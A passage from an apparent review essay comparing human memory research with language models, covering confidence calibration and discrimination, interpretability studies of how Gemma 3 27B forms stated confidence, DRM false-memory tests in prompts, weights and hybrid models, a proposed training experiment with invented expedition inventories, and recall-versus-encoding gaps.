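Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which is the AUC from earlier sections applied to confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

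Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% for every answer, while Model B's is 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence on the 70 right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Stated confidence on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 95% |
| ECE, with bins ten points wide | 0 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

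Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, since all its answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 97.8% and accuracy is 70%. Yet a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error by checking the answers marked 95%. Model A's calibration could also fail on harder questions. If it got only 40 right on the next set while its confidence stayed at 70%, its ECE would rise to 0.30.

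An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones, as with the most similar lures in the experiment by Kirwan and colleagues.

Difficulty also complicates comparisons of AUROC between people and models. Psychologists allow for difficulty by using the ratio meta-d′/d′, which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Metacognition in LLMs*. Here d′ measures how well someone does the task, and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio therefore shows how good the confidence judgements are for a given level of performance.

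### How Gemma 3 27B produces a stated confidence

When a model says it is "90% sure", it may only be repeating a phrase it learned from the way people qualify their answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this question. The researchers studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights, so that they could change its activations and observe the effect on its stated confidence.

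The model answered thousands of general-knowledge questions from its weights, 77.4% of them correctly. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its answer and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without explaining its choice. These ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

A model's activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The request for a rating came after the answer, so the activations at the end of the answer could not have depended on it. If the model computes its confidence only after that request, changing those activations in a way that targets confidence should not affect the rating.

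Kumaran and colleagues focused on three places in the prompt: the line break right after the answer, the token after that (as a control), and the colon just before the rating. They intervened at different layers, the successive stages of computation in the network, of which Gemma 3 27B has 62.

**Steering.** The researchers took 25 questions on which the model had been most confident and 25 on which it had been least confident. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a direction, v. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so v did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then changed the activations r on other questions to

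r + αv

where α sets the strength. Adding v at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21–25. Steering also worked at the colon, but at layers 30–35, and it did nothing at the control token.

**Patching.** The researchers removed the information about the answer by replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one place and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from the colon.

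Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions of similar length. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than the disruption from swapping activations between questions with similar confidence. If the line break held the content of the answer instead of an estimate of its quality, activations from any other question should have been about equally disruptive.

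**Attention blocking.** Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. When the researchers stopped the colon from using the question and answer directly, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked the control token. In a short prompt, stopping the colon from using the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Stopping the line break from using the answer changed about 20%, mostly at layers 22–28. This order suggests that the model evaluates the answer at the line break and then retrieves the result at the colon.

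When the researchers blocked the colon from using the line break, about four in five ratings stayed the same, so the line break is not the only route. In the original, longer prompt, blocking that direct connection had no effect, apparently because the information also passed through the instructions between the two. Blocking every later token from using the line break changed 20% of the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval from the line break as the main mechanism and say others may contribute.

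They also tested whether the model was just reporting its token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first, together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Changing the activations at the start of the answer had no effect on the rating. The rating was not based on phrases such as "probably" either, because the answers contained none.

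These results count against the manner-of-speaking view. The phrases come from human language, but the model chooses among them based on an evaluation it has already made. Steyvers and Peters had suggested that models may not evaluate their own answers separately unless a prompt asks them to, but Gemma apparently does so without being asked.

However, information beyond token probability may not be about whether the answer is true. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. Some of what the line break adds could be bias, such as higher confidence whenever an answer contains a famous name. The six summaries also left out the other answers the model might have given, so the line break may partly reflect how close those answers were in probability to the one it gave.

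The main pattern also appeared with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers, differed only in that replacing its line-break activations with an average had no effect on its ratings, probably because its reasoning already contained much of the same information. Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether telling a model to sound confident changes its evaluation or only how it reports that evaluation.

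The model uses its weights to compute the evaluation whenever the text is in the context window. The evaluation exists in the activations for that text and is not stored in the weights. It also depends on the surrounding prompt. When the model rated the same answers under two prompts, one with the rating instructions before the question and one with them after the answer, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63.

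### Changing the report without changing the answers

Developers can greatly change a model's stated confidence while leaving its answers almost as accurate as before. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Before fine-tuning, both models were overconfident and mostly gave one of a few high figures, such as 85%, 90% or 95%.

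The researchers sampled several answers to each training question and calculated the share that matched the most common answer. They converted this share into a confidence figure based on how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. Then they finetuned the model to give its own most common answer along with that figure. The method did not teach the model correct answers to questions it got wrong.

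On new questions from the three training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17. Accuracy rose by only 0.01, which could be due to chance. On school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The original model's stated confidence therefore barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on these problems, although its repeated answers contained useful information about which were right.

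Models that learned to give a numerical confidence rating for a single answer also did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not reliably improve their ratings. If both tasks used a single internal estimate and training had improved it, training on either task should have helped with the other. The result suggests that training mostly taught the models particular ways of reporting confidence. Training on both tasks produced broader gains.

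People can also improve their calibration with feedback, as Steyvers and Peters point out, so being trainable doesn't make stated confidence meaningless. But a developer can change how a model states its confidence in every copy at once, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. A comparison with human confidence should name the exact model and, where possible, include a signal other than the stated number.

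A larger difference is that people's confidence closely follows the feeling of remembering an event, while none of the experiments on stated confidence shows that a model has such a feeling. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process they found is introspection in any strong sense. The process doesn't require the model to remember giving the answer, because the researchers pasted the answer into a new prompt and the model evaluated it there. It might evaluate another model's answer in the same way.

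### Giving a model the option to say "I don't know"

Models can also express uncertainty without giving a number. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) tested how this affects two kinds of error. It defines confabulations as errors that persist however someone asks the question, and semantic illusions as errors that some change of wording or settings corrects. It counts any wrong answer as confident if the model expresses no doubt in words, regardless of the token probabilities.

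The experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions that the models had to answer from their weights. The initial instructions asked only for an answer. The researchers then added one that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Share of questions the model first got wrong | Answer-only instructions | With the "I don't know" option |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
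| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The option turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions allowed it, these models admitted doubt at least once on most of the questions they could never answer correctly. The option can't reduce the share of semantic illusions in the table, because a question counts as one if the model answers it correctly even once under any condition, even if it says "I don't know" all the other times. The figures therefore don't show how often the models expressed doubt about facts they could sometimes state.

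The remaining 4% are the most worrying, because the model never expressed doubt about them. Seven error-detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of these errors on average, though this varied widely between methods. Methods that looked for expressions of doubt in the text were the worst at finding confabulations. Those that used internal signals were the best of the uncertainty-based methods, which makes sense if the activations contain information that the text doesn't.

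### Confident errors on facts the model can state

Low confidence often accompanies missing knowledge, but an answer given with high confidence can still be wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks for cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can state the right one.

The researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly every time over repeated samples. They then put the same questions in two different settings. In one, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, two students were preparing for a test, and the prompt contained small spelling mistakes. For the questions that the model now got wrong, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which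 measures disagreement in meaning across samples. They did not use the model's stated confidence.

For each measure, the study set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of errors were above it. This threshold was sometimes low. For the base version of Mistral 7B in the child's setting, it was a first-token probability of 0.5, which about 20% of errors exceeded. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more, which is better evidence of certainty. Gemma 2 27B's errors had about the same certainty as those of the smaller 9B version, or slightly higher.

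Llama 3.1 8B made errors with high token probability on the same general-knowledge questions in both settings more often than chance would predict. Of the questions that produced such an error in at least one setting, 27% did so in both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%.

In the Alice and Bob setting, a high token probability might measure the model's certainty about what Bob would say rather than about the fact. The prompt says that Alice is the smarter student and that both only need to pass, and the model supplies Bob's answers, so a wrong answer might be a good prediction of what a weaker student would say. This objection doesn't apply to the child's setting, where the child asks the questions and the model still makes errors.

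*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), checked whether the models really had the knowledge. The researchers steered the activations towards correct answers, reasoning that this can help only if the weights contain the fact. Steering corrected up to 22% of errors on facts the model had seemed to know, and less than 8% of errors on facts it had not seemed to know. The difference supports their classification of errors overall, but steering failed on most of the supposedly known facts, so it can't determine whether a model has stored a particular fact. In 9–43% of cases, the model was certain of a wrong answer despite having the knowledge.

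Models therefore do make confident errors on known facts. But people falsely remember a DRM lure because it resembles the words on the list. Simhi and colleagues changed the setting of a question, not its resemblance to other facts, so their results don't show that models make these errors for the same reason.

### Choosing a signal and scoring lures separately

The choice of signal depends on the human finding being compared. If the finding is that people feel surer of answers that come to mind easily, token probability is the closest counterpart, although a model needs no extra effort to produce an unlikely word. If the finding is about the confidence ratings people give, the model's stated confidence is closer. A finding about "remember" judgements has no established counterpart in a model.

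Whichever signal researchers choose, they should score lures (questions with a tempting wrong answer) separately from other items. Suppose a model answers 80 ordinary questions and 20 lures, and its confidence in each answer is either high or low.

| Type of question | Right, high | Right, low | Wrong, high | Wrong, low | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.83 |
| With a lure | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.30 |
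| All together | 63 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 0.67 |

On the questions with lures, higher confidence goes with more errors, even though the combined AUROC is a respectable 0.67. Kumaran and colleagues measured a similar AUROC, 0.71, for Gemma on general-knowledge questions, but that overall figure can't show whether Gemma's confidence also reverses on some of them. To find out, researchers would need questions for which they can predict which wrong answer the model is likely to give, as psychologists can with the DRM lists.

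## Test a false-memory prediction in the prompt and in the weights

Several research groups have put DRM lists in language models' prompts and asked the models which words were on the lists. Most of the models rejected nearly every critical lure. We can learn little about parametric knowledge from these results, because the list is still in the context window when the model answers. Testing the weights requires a different experiment, in which the model learns related items during training and is then questioned without the list in its prompt.

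### DRM lists in the prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (2025, later revised). They told it to act as a participant in a memory experiment and gave it 120 words from eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. The recognition test had 48 words: 24 from the lists, the eight lures for those lists, and 16 connected with four lists the model had not received.

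GPT-4.1 accepted every studied word, 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues call this "highly consistent with the DRM effect observed in humans", but they give no human rates for comparison, such as those from Roediger and McDermott's first experiment.

Psychologists usually compare such rates as z-scores. In the standard model of recognition, each word produces some amount of familiarity, which varies at random, and a person says "old" when it passes a threshold. The z-score of a share p, written z(p), is the point on a standard normal curve with p of the area to its left. If familiarity varies equally for both types of word, then

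D = z(share of lures accepted) − z(share of unrelated words accepted)

measures how much more familiar the average lure is than the average unrelated word, in standard deviations.

| | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted | z for lures | z for unrelated words | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | −1.21 | −1.62 | 0.41 |
| People, first experiment | 84% | 2% | 0.99 | −2.05 | 3.05 |

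The human difference is more than seven times as large. To match it with the same 5.3% baseline, GPT-4.1 would have had to accept 92% of the lures. The students had recalled the lists before the recognition test, which may have raised their score. But even if we use the weakly related words as the students' baseline, 21% of which they accepted, D is 1.80. People also accepted lures almost as often as words on the list, whereas GPT-4.1 accepted every list word and few lures.

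GPT-4.1 may not have shown even a small effect. It accepted 11.4% of the relevant lures, but each test had only eight, so it accepted fewer than one per test on average. Cao and colleagues do not say how many runs they averaged. If they averaged ten, with 12 unrelated words in each, the difference of 6.1 percentage points between lures and unrelated words would have a standard error of about 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance. More runs would reduce that error but would test the same eight lures again. A model that accepted the same lure in nine runs out of ten and always rejected the other seven would have almost the same acceptance rate as GPT-4.1.

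Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted every studied word and rejected every lure. Each was tested once, so these results also depend on only eight lures. A model that accepts a fifth of all lures would still reject all eight about one time in six, so the results don't rule out a rate that low, but they do rule out one close to the human rate.

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on six models with public weights. They put all the lists in the first message and then asked about one word at a time. The main text describes 12 lists and 168 questions, but the appendix prints 18 lists. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt that varied in wording, punctuation and layout, so the results don't depend on one phrasing.

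| Model | Wrong answers on lures | Wrong answers on unrelated absent words | Wrong answers on list words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the larger models are not susceptible to the human error. Qwen2 7B made the most errors on lures but shows no DRM effect, because it was wrong about unrelated words just as often. Gemma 2 9B does show the effect, but its D is hard to calculate because a rate of 0% has no finite z-score. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials, which gives a D of about 2.2, well above GPT-4.1's. That figure depends heavily on the correction, so researchers should report the percentages as well.

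Within each family the larger model made fewer errors on lures, so today's much stronger models would probably reject them too.

### Why a model can reject a lure in its prompt

A person in a DRM experiment can no longer see the list when *sleep* appears on the recognition test, but a model with the list in its prompt can use attention to compare *sleep* in the question with each word on the list. If *sleep* was on the list, the match is nearly exact. The model can therefore reject the lure when there is no such match, however closely it associates *sleep* with *bed* and *dream*.

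Delay makes little difference for the same reason. Cao and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 arithmetic problems between the list and the test, and it still accepted every studied word. The problems would take up a person's time and attention, but for the model they only add text after the list.

*The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents a prompt test as evidence about weights. The paper compares five kinds of memory, one of which it calls parametric. The researchers gave 24 DRM lists to Qwen2.5-7B, with five runs each, and the model accepted no lures. They report this as a result for both parametric memory and the context window, although the list was in the prompt. They acknowledge that the test mixes the two, and they attribute the model's success to its access to the literal text of the list.

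*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for that explanation. Hybrid models store a prompt in two forms. An attention cache keeps separate numbers for each token, so the model can look up individual words. A recurrent state has a fixed size and changes with every token, like a running summary. The researchers gave a model a list of eight to ten related words, deleted either the cache or the recurrent state after the model had processed the list, and then asked whether a specific word had been on it.

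| Model | Lures accepted, nothing deleted | Lures accepted, summary only | Unrelated words accepted, summary only | List words accepted, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 99% | 18% | 99% |

The models accepted no lures when they had both the cache and the summary, but accepted between 45% and 99% of them with the summary alone. In the summary-only condition, Qwen3.5-4B's D was 2.41, not far from the human 3.05. With the cache alone, three of the models accepted at most 5% of lures. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60%, but it also accepted 56% of unrelated words, so deleting its summary mostly biased it toward answering yes.

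The summary-only condition is the closest published match to the human result, and it suggests that an intact model avoids these errors because it can look words up. Afendulev and colleagues caution that deleting half of a model's record puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could cause some of the errors. In another experiment they avoided this problem by combining the cache from one prompt with the summary from another, but they did not do this with the DRM lists. The summary is also built from the prompt and disappears with the conversation, so even this result doesn't concern facts that the model learned in training.

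### Similarity search in an external memory

An external memory can also produce a lure effect. Many systems search stored notes with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues applied such a model to 24 DRM lists. They counted a word as "recognised" if its vector was close enough to those of the list's words. The system accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%) at a threshold that excluded all unrelated words.

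They describe this as a close match to a human rate of about 55%. But 55% is how often people *recalled* the lure in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. Accepting a word that someone else supplies is recognition, and the rate for that was 84% in the first experiment. The result shows that similarity search produces this kind of error, but the numerical match means little.

*The Price of Meaning* gives a proof of why no threshold can fix the problem. Suppose the lure's vector c is a weighted average of the list words' vectors x_1 to x_k, with weights a_1 to a_k that are not negative and add up to 1. Suppose also that the score f is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. If every list word reaches the threshold τ, then

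f(c) = a_1 f(x_1) + … + a_k f(x_k) ≥ τ

The average of numbers that are all at least τ is also at least τ, so the lure passes too. Real lures are only approximately averages, so the full proof requires every list word to pass by more than the approximation error. Ray Barman and colleagues report that this was true for all 24 lures. If so, a threshold that excludes ten lures must also exclude some words from those ten lists, or let them pass by no more than the approximation error.

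The proof covers only systems that decide using this kind of score. An agent that searches by similarity can still avoid the error by checking whether the notes it finds contain the exact word.

### Association in the weights without a false memory

One DRM-based result does concern the weights. In *Language models and psychological sciences*, Sartori and Orrù (2023) gave 24 DRM lists to GPT-4 and asked for a word highly associated with all the words in each list. GPT-4 produced the original lure for 20 lists and a closely related word for the other four, such as *crime* instead of *thief*. The prompt contained the list but not the lure, so the connection between them had to come from the weights.

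Yet *anger* is the correct answer to that question after *mad*, *fear* and *hate*. Sartori and Orrù did not ask whether *anger* had been on the list, so GPT-4 could not have made the DRM error. The result supports the first step of the activation-monitoring account, activating the lure, but not the second, mistaking its source. GPT-4.1 has presumably learned similar associations, but it still rejected most of the lures.

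Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, simulated both steps with a much simpler system. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the sets of words in simple stories, so it learned which words occur together. The system then stored each DRM list as a unique label plus the network's compressed description of the words. When given the label, the network reconstructed a list from that description. The reconstructed list often included the lure, left out some real words and added other related ones. Longer lists produced the lure more often, as they do in people. *Optimal forgetting* models the same kind of error with a similar network, trained on short excerpts from Wikipedia.

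This comes closer to a test of weights, because the lure comes from associations that the network learned in training and the original list isn't available to check. But the network isn't a language model, and it wasn't trained on the lists, since Spens and Burgess stored compressed descriptions of them separately. To find out what happens when a language model learns the lists themselves, a researcher has to train one on them.

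### How to run the test in the weights

No published study appears to have trained a language model on related items, left one out, and then tested whether the model claims the missing item was among them. Researchers who implant false facts train the model on the same claim they later ask about, so they haven't tested this. The experiment would take six steps.

1. **Invent the material.** Make up 40 historical expeditions and give each a complete inventory of ten related objects, leaving out one object closely related to all of them. The imaginary Tolvane expedition, for instance, carries a map, a chart, a sextant, a telescope and six other navigation aids, but no compass.
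2. **Write the training documents.** Produce letters, museum labels and newspaper articles about each expedition, and have many of them say that the inventory is complete. Otherwise, "yes, it had a compass" would be a sensible guess and not an error. Search every document for the missing object, including plurals and synonyms, because a model that writes the documents may add a compass itself.
3. **Choose unrelated controls.** For each expedition, pick absent objects that have nothing to do with its inventory, such as a violin or a teapot.
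4. **Question the model before training.** Ask about the inventory objects, the lures and the controls. The model can't know the answers, so its replies show what it guesses.
5. **Train several copies.** Start each from the same weights but use a different random seed, and mix in ordinary text.
6. **Ask the same questions again.** Use a fresh session for each, with search and memory features off and no inventory in the prompt.

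If D is the difference between the z-scores for lures and controls, the effect of training is

E = D after training − D before training

The numbers in the following table are invented.

| | Lures accepted before | Controls accepted before | Inventory objects accepted after | Lures accepted after | Controls accepted after | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 12% | 10% | 92% | 46% | 11% | 1.02 |
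| Outcome B | 40% | 10% | 94% | 55% | 18% | 0.01 |

In outcome A, the model accepts lures and controls at almost the same rate before training. After training, it accepts nearly half the lures but hardly any more controls than before. Training on the related objects has made it more likely to accept the missing one.

In outcome B, training made the model slightly more likely to accept both lures and controls. Judged only by the results after training, this outcome looks more impressive, because the model accepts 55% of the lures and 18% of the controls. But it already accepted 40% of the lures before it had any information about the expeditions, presumably because most expeditions carry a compass and few carry a violin. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for lures and 8 for controls, but the same shift in familiarity changes a percentage more near the middle of the scale than near the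 end. In z-scores, the increases were almost equal, at 0.38 for lures and 0.37 for controls.

Better controls prevent this problem. Suppose another imaginary expedition, Osquith, carries kettles, plates, forks and other kitchen equipment, but no spoons. The researcher asks about compasses and spoons for both expeditions. *Compass* is then the lure for Tolvane and the control for Osquith, and *spoon* is the reverse, so a general belief that expeditions carry compasses affects both rates equally. The researcher can also put the compass in Tolvane's inventory and leave out the sextant in half of the training runs. The correct answer to "Did the Tolvane expedition carry a compass?" is then "yes" in those runs and "no" in the others.

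One more comparison tests whether grouping the objects matters. Another set of copies trains on documents that mention the same objects equally often but scatter related objects across expeditions, so that Tolvane has a map, a kettle and a bandage. If these copies attribute a compass to Tolvane as often as the others do, learning a set of related objects does not cause the error.

### Training runs, question forms and the strength of association

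The number of training runs matters more than the number of questions. Asking one trained copy a thousand questions gives a precise estimate for that copy, but a copy trained with another random seed might give a different result. Suppose six runs have effects of 1.3, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.8. Their mean is 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the effect is unlikely to come from one unusual run. The interval accounts for variation between runs but not between lures, so the design uses 40 expeditions instead of eight.

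The researcher can also vary the form of the question to guard against other mistakes. A model that answers yes to "Did the Tolvane expedition carry a compass?" should answer no to "Did the Tolvane expedition leave without a compass?" If it answers yes to both, its answers reflect a tendency to agree rather than a belief about the compass. Another option is to offer a choice between a compass and an unrelated object. Recording the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can reveal changes too small to alter the answer.

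Asking the model to list everything the expedition carried is closer to human recall, but the result is harder to interpret. Once the model has written "map, chart, sextant, telescope", those words are in its context window and may lead it to write "compass". To separate this effect from what the model stored, the researcher can note where in the list the lure appears and compare the lists with the yes-or-no results.

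The human findings also suggest which lists should make the model accept the lure more often. Deese found that lists with stronger associations to the lure produced more false recall. Before training, a researcher could measure how often the model names *compass* when given each object on the list, then check whether the effect is larger for inventories with stronger associations. The researcher could also vary the number of related objects from four to ten, since longer lists produce more errors in people and in Spens and Burgess's simulation. If the effect increased with both association strength and list length, the resemblance to the human error would be much harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

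A lure effect near zero is informative only if the model learned the inventories. If it accepts 92% of the objects that were in them and no more lures than controls, the human prediction has failed for that model and that amount of training. If it accepts only 15% of the inventory objects, the training was too weak to test the prediction. It helps to test copies of the model saved at several points in training, because a lure effect might appear early and vanish once the model has learned the inventories exactly.

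Finally, the researcher should put the same inventories in the prompt of a copy that was not trained on them. If that copy rejects the compass and the trained copies accept it, the difference comes from whether the information is in the prompt or the weights, since the model and the questions are the same. Even then, the trained copies would have made a false claim about an expedition without reporting a memory of reading about it.

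### Common faults in DRM tests on models

Cao and colleagues, de Langis and colleagues, and Ray Barman and colleagues all used published DRM lists. These lists have appeared in papers, textbooks and websites for decades, often with the lure and an explanation of the effect. A model may therefore have learned that people falsely remember *sleep*, and this knowledge of the experiment could lead it to reject the lure or to name it when asked for an associate. New lists avoid this problem, and researchers can generate many of them with the software described in *From vector spaces to DRM lists* (Petilli, Marelli and colleagues, 2024).

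A model asked to act as a participant may accept a lure because it is imitating participants in studies it has learned about. GPT-4.1's low rate of accepting lures suggests that it rarely did so, but a later model might be better at imitating them. Researchers can test for this by also asking the model, without the role, which words appear in the text and comparing the answers.

Many comparisons also lack a human baseline. De Langis and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted 70% of the lures, but their appendix uses an accuracy of 63%, which would mean people accepted only 37%. They give no human rate for unrelated words with either figure, so a reader can't calculate D. A useful comparison needs the rates for list words, lures and unrelated words, for both people and the model, on the same kind of test.

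## Memory-research predictions that hold for language models

We can derive testable predictions about language models from at least four findings about human memory, even after leaving out the occasion on which a person learned something. The evidence for these predictions is uneven, and researchers have so far tested interference more on facts in the prompt than on facts stored in the weights.

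| Human finding | Result in models | Store tested | Why it needs no learning occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People often can't recall things they have stored | Leading models fail on many facts that they can complete in the original text | Weights | It compares two ways of asking for the same fact |
| Facts that share a person or place interfere with one another | Models accept more false combinations when items appear in more facts | Context window | It depends on the number of facts |
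| Recall drifts towards what usually goes together | Models add typical details to a story from their training | Weights | It depends on regularities across many experiences |
| Familiar terms make a question seem answerable | Signals for familiar names reduce refusals to answer | Weights | Familiarity can build up over many exposures |

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished the information available in a person's memory from the part that is accessible at a given moment. In 1966 he and Zena Pearlstone had students learn lists of words grouped into categories. Students given the category names at the test recalled more words than students who were not. The second group had therefore stored words they could not recall without a cue.

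In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) applied a similar distinction to the knowledge stored in language models' parameters. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig.

To find out whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words, and ask it to continue. In a second version, a direct question replaces the last sentence. To find out whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two wordings ask for the club and two ask for the band. They sample eight answers to each question q and calculate

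g(q) = c_q / (c_q + i_q)

where c_q is the number of correct answers and i_q the number of incorrect ones. The model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tests with the article's text, and recallable if it passes all four of the other questions. The encoding tests never allow thinking, meaning text that a model writes to itself before answering, because the model might then work out a fact it hadn't stored.

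GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25–33% of them (the paper's results section gives 26–34%). With thinking, they still could not recall 11–12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

The definitions create part of this gap. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question, whatever its form, would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all four of another set only 66% of the time. Real results are not independent, since a model that can answer one wording can usually answer another, but the exact size of the gap still means little. Even so, GPT-5 failed on 17% of encoded facts when the questions followed the article's order, and on more when they reversed it.

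The article's text may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that the text does not give away. Another check would be to run the encoding test on articles about events that happened after a model's training data ended. The model can't have stored those facts, so its score would show how often it can guess correctly from the text.

Comparisons that use the same definitions throughout are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles and could directly recall 63.3% of the facts it had encoded. For the most-viewed fifth, it had encoded 99.5% and could directly recall 84.6% of those. Gemini therefore could not directly recall about 40% of the facts from the least-viewed articles, but it had encoded roughly six in seven of those facts.

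Calderon and colleagues conclude that rarity now affects recall more than encoding, because the gap between the two groups of articles is 21 percentage points for recall and 5 for encoding. But encoding is close to its ceiling, where even a large effect hardly changes the percentage. In z-scores, the gap is larger for encoding (0.98) than for recall (0.68). The results show that most errors on rare facts are failures of recall, but they don't show that rarity harms recall more than encoding.

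With thinking, the reasoning models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also made their answers to a given question more consistent, so the gain did not come from more varied guesses. Since the facts require no chain of reasoning, Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. The text a model writes while thinking enters its context window and can serve as a cue, much as the category names did for Tulving's students.

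Researchers have compared a language model's failure to recall a stored fact with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person feels sure of knowing a word but can't produce it. When Roger Brown and David McNeill read out definitions of rare words in 1966, people in this state could often give the word's first letter. The comparison holds for the stored information, because extra effort can retrieve it in both cases. However, the experiment on language models did not measure whether a model gives any sign of knowing a fact that it fails to recall. A researcher could record the model's stated confidence before it thinks, and the probability it assigns to the right answer, then check whether either predicts which facts thinking will recover.

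The models in this experiment are older than today's leading ones, so current percentages may differ. A wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is missing from a model's weights. Prompting the model with the kind of text in which it probably learned the fact is another way to check.

### Interference between facts that share a name

The fan of an item is the number of different facts associated with it. In experiments John Anderson first reported in 1974, people learned sentences such as "The doctor is in the park" and later had to recognise them. They took longer when the doctor or the park had appeared in several sentences, a result known as the fan effect.

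ACT-R, a computer model of human thought based on Anderson's work, represents the effect with a formula for the activation of a fact i:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j (S − ln fan_j)

Higher activation makes a fact faster and easier to retrieve. B_i is the fact's own strength, which grows with use. Each j is a cue, here the person or the place, and W_j is the share of attention it gets. S is the maximum strength of a link between a cue and a fact.

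The logarithm comes from the probability that a given fact is the one needed. If the doctor appears in n facts and each is equally likely to be needed, that probability is 1/n, and ln(1/n) is −ln n. When the W_j add up to 1, raising the fan of both cues from 1 to 2 lowers activation by 0.69, and raising it from 1 to 20 lowers it by about 3. The fan term depends on the number of facts and not on when a person learned them, so it could apply to any store of facts that share names.

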